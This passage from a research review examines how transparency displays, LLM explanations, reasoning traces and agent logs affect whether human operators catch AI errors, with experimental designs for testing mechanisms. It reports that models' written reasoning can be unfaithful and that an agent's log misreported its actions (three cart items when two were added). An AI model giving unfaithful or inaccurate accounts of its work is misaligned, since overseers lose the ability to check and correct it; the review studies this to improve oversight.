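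The decisions also take much longer. People judged a pair of aircraft in about two seconds, while Gegoff's participants took around 15 seconds to choose a vehicle. In that time an operator may read the graph, search the map, add up scores and compare them. Evidence probably doesn't build up at a steady rate across these steps. In piecewise models, an accumulator can start only after an earlier step has finished, but Strickland and colleagues warn that the separate parameter values in such models are hard to estimate.

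Strickland and colleagues suggest a simpler check for experiments with too little data to fit the model. If people use inhibition, correct advice should make them more accurate, and wrong advice should make them both less accurate and slower. In the vehicle task, however, correct rejections could also be slow because operators redo the calculation after finding a mistake, which takes time even if the advice doesn't affect how they weigh the evidence. The aircraft aid didn't have this problem because it gave an answer with no reasons to check.

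### Decisions made over several steps

In some tasks, people have to act to get each new piece of evidence, which makes their evidence gathering visible. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, used such a task to study transparency. They analysed data from 126 people who steered a simulated ship among six others. One of the six was hostile and responded to the participant's moves, either by approaching (hunting) or by copying them to keep its distance (shadowing). About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so a single move was weak evidence. Participants could make between five and 35 moves before naming the hostile ship and its behaviour.

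From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. For half of the participants, it also gave a reason, for example that ship 2 had been shadowing them for 13 of the last 15 moves. The number of moves participants made before stopping measures how much evidence they collected. Under an evidence-accumulation model, more caution should have increased both the number of moves and accuracy, while better evidence should have increased accuracy, reduced the number of moves, or both.

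Here too, giving participants the reason for a recommendation raised their trust, from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7, without clearly changing their decisions. They made an average of 16.5 moves with the reason and 15.1 without it (p = 0.24), and their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.45). They followed 74% of the wrong recommendations with the reason and 68% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance (p = 0.39).

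People seem to have read the reason at least once. When it first appeared, they paused for 2.3 seconds before their next move, compared with 1.7 seconds before the previous one. Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering all the ships' movements may have left people with too little capacity to use the reason. They also suggest that the reason gave people information they could already see. Participants who named the right ship also named the right behaviour 93% of the time, with or without the reason. If the second explanation is right, the display added very little evidence.

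The aid itself made participants much more accurate. They were right 75% of the time with it, and they made about 16 moves instead of 20. But they may have stopped too soon. In simulations, the aid's accuracy approached its maximum of 94% only after about 24 moves, and participants who made more moves were more accurate.

*(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, by Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), tested a way to make people collect more evidence. Participants in a similar ship task first had to gather a large amount of evidence and use the aid often. When they could then choose how much to gather and when to use the aid, they gathered less and used the aid less often than the training had required, but they performed better than on unaided trials. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the training and how much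 from having the aid. The paper uses its keyword "evidence accumulation" to mean the amount of evidence people chose to collect. It reports no accumulator model and doesn't compare more and less transparent displays.

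## When the reasoning shown comes from a language model

When the Recommender does not account for the rain, the missing symbol in its bar graph reveals the mistake, because the graph and the recommendation come from the same calculation. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces its explanation as text. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the system actually reached its answer, and an LLM's explanation may not be faithful.

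Suppose a language model recommended vehicle 1 in the rain example and wrote that it had checked the weather on both routes and that vehicle 1 uses less fuel, 40 compared with 45. The fuel score contains the same mistake as the Recommender's bar, but the sentence about the weather hides the gap that would have revealed it. To find the mistake, the operator would have to go back to the map and redo the sum.

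Each proposed mechanism relies on the display exposing the aid's errors:

- **Attention:** Reading the reasons more closely catches errors only if something in them looks different when the advice is wrong.
- **Mental models:** Operators can learn when a system fails only if its explanations reflect how it works.
- **Cognitive load:** An explanation saves work only if checking it takes less effort than doing the task alone.
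- **Trust calibration:** Trust can rise and fall with the quality of each recommendation only if good and bad ones come with different-looking reasons.
- **Evidence accumulation:** Reasons that look equally good for right and wrong answers favour whatever the system recommends, so they work like excitation and don't improve the evidence.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a justification of an answer from an account of how the model arrived at it. A reader who can check every step of a proof doesn't need to know how the model produced it. Faithfulness matters more when the reader wants to know which information a model used or what it is trying to do. In a preliminary study with 16 people, nine took ChatGPT's explanations as at least somewhat faithful, and three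 who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea that they were faithful.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2025 paper from the model developer Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as evidence that a model's written reasoning is not always faithful to what the model is doing.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

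Some of the best evidence that explanations can reduce misuse comes from a maze study that didn't involve a language model. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, much as the expected-value account of attention predicts. Their participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could find the error by following the path, without solving the maze.

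In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced misuse in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no detectable difference in small ones (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). Small mazes are easy to solve without help, so the path saves little work. The estimate for medium mazes suggested a benefit but was too imprecise to confirm one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave other participants the same path as a written list of moves, such as "left, up, right", so they had to match each word to a square in the maze. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the highlighted path. An exploratory comparison found no difference between the written list and no explanation.

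In a further study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, which made errors easier to see, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. In another study, with 114 people, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced misuse.

These results support the idea that showing a system's reasoning changes decisions by making its answers easier to check. They also count against the idea that any explanation makes people more likely to agree, since the written list did not increase misuse. But the list of moves contained no persuasive wording. A language model's explanation also requires the reader to match statements to something outside the text, but it may sound convincing as well.

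### Longer explanations and links to sources

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people could tell from a model's explanation if its answer was right. The 301 participants read answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models.

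The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so these probabilities contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

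In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, in about nine words. Participants' confidence rose with length, but the AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version, with moderate evidence for no difference (Bayes factor 0.23).

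Multiplying z(AUC) by √2 converts an AUC into a rough d′. This gives about 0.14 for the long explanations and 0.25 for the bare statements, compared with about 2 in the Recommender experiments. Participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and those answering trivia questions were told not to look anything up, so they had nothing like the map to check the explanation against. In these conditions, the extra text persuaded people without helping them check the answers.

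The researchers had also instructed the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and people were more confident when the wording was more confident. When the researchers kept only the responses where the wording roughly matched the model's internal probability, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, and no participant saw a consistently matched set. But it suggests that even a few words can help if they reflect something true about the model.

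In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation from that of links to sources. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The agreement rates below are from the paper, and d′ and c are calculated from them.

| Theta's response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | d′ | c |
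|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Without sources, d′ is negative because people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation mainly made people more willing to agree, which is consistent with persuasion. Adding sources raised d′ by about 0.5 and barely changed c, which fits with sources making answers easier to check.

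However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and about 20% when there were no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links were also a cue in themselves, since 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources.

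Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported a "yes" answer to whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put the populations at about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so Brazil has roughly half. A careful reader can catch the error from the contradiction, as with a missing rain symbol. Participants still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap.

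Linking each claim more closely to its evidence may not be enough to change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a 26-person experiment on an interface that did this for a language model's answers about research papers. The interface lowered trust in the model (p = 0.015) but didn't significantly change reliance on it (p = 0.31). One possible reason is that participants had little time to edit the model's text.

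### Reading a model's reasoning trace

Many newer models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of this text instead of the full version. The researchers tested full traces, summaries, and explanations that another model wrote afterwards. They gave high school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four with right answers and four with wrong ones. Each condition had 25 participants, who judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for good judgements. As before, d′ and c are derived.

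| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Later explanation in favour | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Later explanation for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share was lower with the full reasoning trace (42%) than with the answer alone (47%), which contradicts their conclusion that traces increase false trust. Participants accepted more right answers when they saw the trace and no more wrong ones, as in the pooled Recommender experiments.

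People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the paper's preferred format, which argues both for and against the answer. But each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference of seven percentage points from the answer-only condition could easily be due to chance.

Other results in the paper fit persuasion better. Participants accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached it, and 36% of the time when they didn't. Yet they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (56% versus 67%). Participants weren't randomly assigned to find a trace helpful, but their feeling of understanding was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

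How helpful an explanation felt was also a poor guide to where it came from. Participants rated the full traces helpful 57% of the time and the later explanations in favour 83% of the time, although a different model had written the later ones. An operator could therefore form a clear mental model of a process that never took place.

Reading a full trace also takes effort. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people each rated one of four kinds of reasoning text. Raw traces from the model DeepSeek R1 were rated harder to understand than summaries or later explanations of them. Workload ratings also differed between kinds of trace, which supports the idea of added load. But participants only rated the text, so the study doesn't show whether the load made their decisions worse.

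*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes a larger experiment that tested what happens when people know that the model lacks an important fact. In it, 752 people predicted whether job candidates would be hired. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI knew each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, the most heavily weighted of the three factors. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. In each round, participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's.

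| In the second 20 rounds | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final choices that agreed with the AI | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy over the first 20 rounds | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

The missing factor, personality fit, resembles the missing rain symbol, except that participants knew about it in advance. They still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning, and they gained less from their extra knowledge. This result is some of the better evidence for persuasion, because the reasoning contained no information about personality fit.

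However, the effect is only about four percentage points, and agreement includes accepting good advice as well as bad. The smaller gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because reasoning reportedly improved accuracy slightly in the first 20 rounds, which left less room for improvement in the next 20.

Length did not affect agreement, unlike in Steyvers's experiment. The brief version may have been long enough to persuade, since it contained one complete line of argument (the extensive version contained three). Participants had also committed to their own choice first, which may have made them less sensitive to the amount of text.

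### Reviewing what an agent did

Agents built on language models can carry out a whole task and leave a log of their actions. The reviewer then has to check what the agent did as well as whether its conclusion makes sense. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks such as comparing the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave the wrong result. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

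Another participant ordered a pizza and side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Because the log itself was wrong, the participant could have caught the mistake only by checking the cart.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A text summary linked statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct result and the assumptions the agent had made. When the result was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification.

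People who missed errors often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is consistent with persuasion and may be why the flowchart did worst. The specification directed people to the assumptions they needed to check, but they also took longest with it, about nine minutes when the result was wrong. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers marked a requirement as complete whenever it was listed as complete in the log, even if it wasn't, so the specification could repeat the log's mistakes.

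A final study tested a new interface based on these findings. In its small sample, participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations) but were not meaningfully more accurate (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and sometimes it had a defect that made the checks fail. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the defects that the checks didn't catch, while remaining highly confident.

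Some participants had tried to check, but they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect, or saw evidence of it and misinterpreted it. When a check fails, the error is easy to find, as it was with the blue path in the maze. With silent defects, an operator can spend effort on verification and still not do the check that would reveal the defect.

### From single choices to hours of work

In most of these experiments, participants make one judgement about one answer. This lets researchers calculate hit rates, but it leaves out several parts of supervising an agent that works for hours.

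A person supervising an agent also has to decide when to look at what it is doing. Participants in an experiment see a recommendation and are expected to respond to it, whereas a supervisor may be doing something else while the agent acts. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants wanted to do other things while the agent worked, but found the long logs cumbersome when they came back to them.

Errors can also be spread thinly across a long task. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, two of them wrong, and the supervisor checks 20 steps at random and always recognises a wrong one. The supervisor would miss both errors about 81% of the time. A high d′ on single choices is therefore weak evidence of how many errors a person would find in a long task. Such sampling is realistic. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking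 and rules of thumb.

Rejecting the final result may come too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file. The same paper cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers. The method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. Choosing between Plan A and Plan B doesn't test how people oversee an agent that is already acting, because nothing happens until the operator decides.

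Longer tasks may not have a single right answer. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants changed their goals after seeing partial results, and one noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but decided that was good enough. Researchers can't score such a decision as a hit or a false alarm without deciding whose standard to use.

Finally, the answers were wrong half the time in the experiments by Kim and by Palod, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. When Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Someone supervising an agent that rarely fails sees weeks of good work before the first serious error.

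## How to test one mechanism against another

Bhaskara ended her 2017 review by asking researchers to measure operators' situation awareness and the accuracy of their mental models directly, because the field's explanation depended on both. She also asked which types of information help in which situations, and whether time pressure or extra work would cancel the benefit. In 2020, she reviewed the theory and evidence again with Skinner and Loft in *Agent Transparency*.

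In 2022, the National Academies committee set four research objectives for displays: which information to show, how to show it, when to show it, and what to do about systems that keep learning. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 76 articles and called for research on the mechanisms that link a team's inputs, such as training or the agent's characteristics, to its results. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* (2023), a preprint review, recommends systematic experiments and quantitative models.

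In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues called for eye tracking or information unmasking to study how people develop strategies for using the information on a display. In information unmasking, operators uncover parts of the display one at a time.

| Proposal | Source | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure situation awareness | Bhaskara | Partly done, but the Recommender experiments have relied on other measures |
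| Measure the accuracy of mental models | Bhaskara | Not done directly |
| Separate the types of information | Bhaskara, National Academies | Partly done: researchers have separated the recommendation from the information behind it, but not reasoning from projections |
| Add time pressure and other work | Bhaskara | Done in the vehicle task |
| Compare ways of displaying the same information | National Academies | Partly done |
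| Compare information given before, during and after a decision, or on request | National Academies | Partly done, mostly for information on request |
| Study transparency in systems that learn and change | National Academies | Not done in these tasks |
| Identify the links between inputs and results | O’Neill and colleagues | Partly done: accumulation models describe how people use advice, but not how transparency changes this |
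| Use eye tracking or unmasking | Tatasciore and colleagues | Not done in the vehicle task |
| Test experts in realistic simulations | Tatasciore and colleagues | Partly done, with small samples |

Researchers have learned more about when transparency helps than about why it helps. For example, the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance without adding workload, but an average benefit to both doesn't show that one caused the other.

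### What each mechanism predicts

The table shows the results we would expect from each mechanism if researchers added the bar graph to the vehicle task and only that mechanism were at work. These are deductions from the accounts, not findings.

| The graph works by... | Gaze | Answers to questions | After the graph disappears | With a second task | Decision times | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
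| Drawing attention to the aid's reasoning | More shifts between graph and map | Better about whatever people looked at | Benefit ends | Benefit shrinks if the task occupies the eyes | Longer when people compare graph and map | Rise only if people make that comparison |
| Building a mental model | With practice, more looks where the aid tends to fail | Better at predicting errors in new missions | Some benefit remains | Benefit mostly survives once learned | Shorter with practice | Rise most on missions where the aid often fails |
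| Reducing mental work | Less time on the raw scores | Better only if people use the spare time to check | Benefit ends | Benefit grows | Shorter | Rise only if people use the spare time to check |
| Raising overall trust | Fewer looks at the map | Higher estimates of the aid's reliability | Higher trust lasts for a while | Little immediate change | Shorter for acceptances | Fall |
| Giving Plan A a head start | Early looks at the green borders | No change | Effect ends | No clear prediction | Shorter for acceptances | Fall |
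| Strengthening inhibition of Plan B | No clear change | No change | Effect ends | No clear prediction | Longer for correct rejections | Fall |

Situation awareness has no row because several of these mechanisms could improve it. Questions about the current mission would measure the improvement but not identify which mechanism caused it. The trust row assumes that the graph makes the aid look better. If the graph showed that the aid was unreliable, trust would fall and most of the predictions in that row would reverse.

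No single measurement separates all six mechanisms. Removing the graph distinguishes a mental model from a lighter load, but not a lighter load from better attention. A second task helps distinguish those last two, and decision times help distinguish a head start from inhibition. Several mechanisms can operate at once and partly cancel each other out, so an experiment needs at least two or three of these measurements to be informative.

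### Tracking the eyes

Eye tracking shows whether an operator looked at the graph, for how long, and where they looked next. The usual summary is the percentage of time spent on each area, but this leaves out the order of the looks. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, used a measure of how predictable each shift of gaze is:

H = −Σᵢ Pᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂ Pᵢⱼ

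Pᵢ is the share of looks at area i, and Pᵢⱼ is the chance that someone looking at area i looks next at area j. Suppose two operators divide their looks equally between the recommendation, the graph and the map. The first always goes from the recommendation to the graph, then to the map, then back to the recommendation, so every shift is certain and H is zero. The second is equally likely to move to either of the other two areas, so H is 1 bit. Both operators could still spend the same percentage of time on each area.

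A low value doesn't mean an operator is checking carefully, because one who only looks back and forth between Plan A and the green borders would also score zero. For the vehicle task, counting shifts between the graph and the map would be more useful. In the rain example, researchers would want to know whether the operator looked at both the fuel bar and the rain symbol.

Even then, looking at something doesn't mean understanding it. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies that compared how people look at AI-generated and other material, warns that one gaze pattern can have several causes. Longer viewing can reflect interest, effort or confusion, and people can shift their attention without moving their eyes. The review recommends that researchers combine gaze with other evidence, such as accuracy and response times, and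 infer only when the task or other evidence supports it that someone was checking.

Using gaze to measure trust adds another uncertain step. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, trained a machine-learning model to recognise from eye movements whether people trusted an alarm system too much, too little or about the right amount. They analysed data from ten people, who each made 120 decisions but rated their trust only after every sixth one. They filled in the missing ratings with a model of how trust changes, so some of the trust levels they predicted from eye movements were estimates rather than ratings people had given.

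The researchers also told participants how reliable the system would be in each session, so a change in gaze between sessions could come from what participants had just been told or from the number of false alarms they were seeing. Gaze might still be a practical warning sign of poorly calibrated trust, but even if it predicts trust, that doesn't show that trust caused the decision.

### Uncovering information piece by piece

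Unmasking gives a clearer record of what the operator consulted. The experimenter covers the bars and map symbols, and the operator clicks to reveal each one. Vered and colleagues used an on-request display that came close to this.

Researchers could use the record to divide wrong acceptances into two groups. If an operator accepted vehicle 1 without uncovering the rain symbol, the missing check is enough to explain the error, and designers might make the symbol harder to overlook. If the operator uncovered both the symbol and the fuel bar, the error arose later, when the operator compared them or decided what the difference meant. Designers might then explain how the factors affect the scores.

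But covering the information makes it slower to check. In the rain example, matching the graph to the map takes about seven steps. If uncovering each item adds one second, a full check takes seven seconds longer, which is a lot when people usually decide in about 16 seconds. Some operators would skip a check they would have made with a quick glance, so the experiment would overstate how often people neglect the information.

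Researchers can test for this by giving another group the same display with nothing covered. If the two groups make similar decisions, the record of clicks probably describes normal behaviour. If they don't, the effort of looking affects decisions, which is evidence for the attention account. In either case, a click doesn't prove that someone read what it revealed.

### Taking the display away

A transfer test shows whether people learned something that lasts. In one version, three groups use the same aid. The first has the graph throughout, the second loses it for the final block, and the third never has it. Suppose their d′ in the final block is 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7. Then the graph raises d′ by 0.4 for people who still have it, and those who lost it keep half of that gain, 0.2.

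The second group might also do badly for a reason unrelated to mental models. The graph did the sums for them, so they had less practice doing sums themselves. They could know more about the Recommender's weaknesses than the third group and still score no better. Researchers could reduce this problem by first training everyone to calculate scores by hand, and could detect it by including missions without advice in the final block.

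If participants keep some of the benefit without the graph, that doesn't prove they have a mental model either, because they may have become more trusting or found a shortcut that works without it. To help distinguish these explanations, a test could give participants new missions and ask them to predict, before each recommendation appears, which factors the Recommender is likely to leave out. Participants with an accurate mental model should do better than chance, but greater trust alone shouldn't improve their predictions.

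### Adding a second task

Researchers have to choose the second task with a mechanism in mind, because different tasks compete for different resources. Remembering a list of spoken numbers would use memory but leave the eyes free, while following a moving target would keep the eyes busy and use less memory. Comparing their effects would reveal more about the mechanism than adding workload in general.

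Cui and colleagues' results show that it matters how an experiment makes participants busier. They reanalysed data from students who kept a target centred, watched gauges with a 70% reliable alarm, and responded to radio messages. The students' eye movements became more predictable when the target was harder to control (H fell from 0.23 to 0.19), but less predictable when messages were more frequent (H was 0.22, compared with 0.19 with fewer messages).

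Participants can also protect one task at the expense of the other, so researchers have to score both tasks and tell participants how much each is worth. The graph has freed up effort if people remember more of the numbers while their vehicle choices stay the same, but not if their vehicle choices improve while they forget more of the numbers.

### Fitting a model

In an evidence accumulation model, different combinations of parameter changes can produce similar data. Before fitting the model to the vehicle task, researchers need to simulate decisions from known parameter values and check that the fitting method recovers those values.

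They would also need much more data. With an 80% reliable Recommender, matching the aircraft experiment's 120 wrong recommendations per person would take 600 missions per display. At 16 seconds per mission, two displays would take more than five hours, not counting training, feedback or breaks. Making the Recommender wrong half the time would shorten the experiment, but people would have a good reason to treat its advice differently. A simpler vehicle task with faster decisions may be better.

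A model that fits well describes what changed in the decision but doesn't fully explain why. If the graph increases the rate of evidence for the right vehicle, participants might have looked in better places, or they might have looked in the same places and found the information easier to use. Eye tracking or a second task could help distinguish these explanations.

### Mediation analysis

Researchers often test a mechanism by measuring a possible middle step, called a mediator. For example, the graph might lead people to compare it with the map more often, and these comparisons might help them reject bad advice. Mediation analysis estimates the two links with a pair of equations:

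M = i₁ + aX + error

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + error

X is the display (0 for the plain one and 1 for the detailed one), M is the number of comparisons per mission, and Y is the correct rejection rate. The constants i₁ and i₂ are the intercepts. The effect of the display on comparisons is a, and the association between comparisons and correct rejections, with the display held constant, is b. Their product, a × b, is the indirect effect, and c′ is the display's effect by other routes.

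If the graph adds two comparisons per mission and each comparison raises correct rejections by three percentage points, the indirect effect is 2 × 3 = 6 points. If correct rejections rise by eight points in total, the other two points are the direct effect.

The estimate of *a* is trustworthy because chance decides who gets the graph. But participants decide how many comparisons to make, so *b* can reflect differences between people. In the made-up results below, comparisons have no effect. Operators who are better at the arithmetic compare more often, and their skill also leads them to reject more bad advice.

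| | Plain display: comparisons | Plain display: correct rejections | Detailed display: comparisons | Detailed display: correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able operators | 1 | 60% | 2 | 60% |
| More able operators | 3 | 80% | 4 | 80% |

The graph adds one comparison for everyone, so a is 1. With either display, people who make two more comparisons reject 20 percentage points more of the bad advice, so b is 10. The analysis therefore gives an indirect benefit of 10 points and, since the total effect is zero, a direct harm of 10 points, but neither effect exists.

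Testing each person with both displays would expose this mistake, because every operator makes one more comparison and gets no better. It wouldn't remove influences that change during the session, such as tiredness or practice. The timing of measurements can also mislead, as when participants rate their trust only after a block of trials. A mediation analysis of the whole chain that Bhaskara described would face these problems at every step.

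### Changing the middle step

A stronger test assigns the middle step at random as well. In the made-up example, researchers could require half of the participants to make an extra comparison on every mission. Their correct rejection rates would stay at 60% and 80%, which would show that the comparisons don't help. Explaining the aid to a random half of the participants would do the same for mental models. Similar experiments could test the other mechanisms:

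- To test cognitive load, researchers could provide a free calculator that adds up the scores but shows none of the aid's reasoning. If it helps as much as the graph does, the saved arithmetic may be enough to explain the benefit.
- To test trust, they could present identical information in a more or less professional style. The National Academies committee draws on Lee and See's account to argue that familiar terms and formats can make an explanation more credible regardless of what it says.
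- To test for a head start, they could delay Plan A until operators have seen enough to form their own view. The first self-selection experiment delayed the advice for six seconds, but it also hid the vehicles' scores during that time, so participants couldn't have worked out an answer.

These changes can have side effects. Requiring people to compare the graph with the map may suggest to them that the aid is often wrong, and they might reject more bad advice only because they have become suspicious. The hit rate can help distinguish this from better checking, since general suspicion should also make people reject more good advice, while better checking should not. The evidence would also be more convincing if two different ways of encouraging comparison, such as an instruction and a clearer layout, produced the same result.

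### Taking the display apart

To find out which parts of the high-transparency display change decisions, researchers could start with a plain set of bars and make two additions independently:

| | No green borders or marks | Green borders and marks |
|---|---|---|
| No symbols or amounts | Bars only | Bars and the aid's verdicts |
| Symbols and amounts | Bars and the aid's working | Everything |

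If the borders mainly persuade people, they should increase hits and reduce correct rejections. If the symbols and amounts make checking easier, they should increase both. Adding all of them at once could then increase hits without changing correct rejections, as the combined display usually has. This experiment would show whether correct rejections stay the same because two opposite effects cancel out.

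Different kinds of uncertainty also need to be tested separately. The National Academies committee describes four: uncertainty about the data, which can be missing, old or unreliable; about how to interpret the data; about what will happen next; and about whether a course of action will succeed. The report's age in Wright's convoy task concerned the data, the Recommender's confidence labels concerned the chance that its advice was right, and Mercado's note about fog concerned what would happen to a vehicle's speed. These studies may have reached different results partly because they showed different kinds of uncertainty. An experiment could test this by showing each kind in the same task, with displays of similar length.

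### How many people an experiment needs

Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 73 participants for their self-selection experiments. They based this on an effect of d = 0.43 in their earlier work, where each person had used both displays. Here, d is the average difference between the displays divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people (it is unrelated to the d′ that measures sensitivity). They wanted 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. With the usual 5% significance level, a good approximation is:

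n ≈ (1.96 + 1.645)² / d² = 13.0 / 0.185 ≈ 70

A small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation brings the number to 73.

An experiment that gives each display to a different group needs many more people, because differences in general ability don't cancel out as they do when each person uses both displays. If people's scores with the two displays correlate at 0.5, the equivalent effect between groups is also 0.43. Each group then needs about 2 × 13.0 / 0.185 ≈ 141 people, or 142 after the correction, for a total of 284. With a correlation of 0.7, the equivalent effect shrinks to 0.33 and the total rises to about 470.

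Tests of mechanisms often need still more people because they look for an interaction, which is a change in one effect under different conditions. For example, testing whether a second task reduces the benefit of the graph requires estimating that benefit with and without the second task, then subtracting one estimate from the other. The difference contains the noise from both estimates and can be smaller than the benefit itself.

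| What the experiment has to detect | Each person does every condition | Each condition has its own group |
|---|---|---|
| The graph helps | 73 people | 284 people |
| A second task removes the whole benefit | About 143 people | About 1,130 people |
| A second task halves the benefit | About 565 people | About 4,500 people |

The middle column assumes that a person's benefit without the second task doesn't predict their benefit with it, and that each person completes a full set of missions under every condition. Researchers need fewer people if those who benefit more without the task also tend to benefit more with it. They need more people if they split the usual number of missions among more conditions, because each estimate is then noisier.

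Given these numbers, one experiment is unlikely to settle a question such as whether a second task weakens the benefit. Strong manipulations are preferable because, if the attention account is right, an experiment needs about a quarter as many participants when the second task would abolish the benefit as when it would only halve it.

### Too few wrong recommendations

Adding participants doesn't fully solve the problem with correct rejections. Suppose everyone's true correct rejection rate is 70% with both displays, and each block contains ten wrong recommendations. By chance alone, one person's measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, and the difference between their two blocks has a standard deviation of about 20. With 73 people, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference then extends at least 4.7 points on either side of the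 estimate.

The experiment could therefore easily miss a true improvement of three or four points. With 40 wrong recommendations per block, the margin would fall to about 2.3 points. If the system is 80% reliable, that would take 200 missions with each display, or several sessions per person.

### What a null result means

A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that transparency has no effect on correct rejections. Researchers should first decide which changes would be too small to matter, for example those under five points in either direction. A confidence interval from −1 to 4 points would then support the claim that any effect is unimportant, while one from −6 to 7 would leave the question open.

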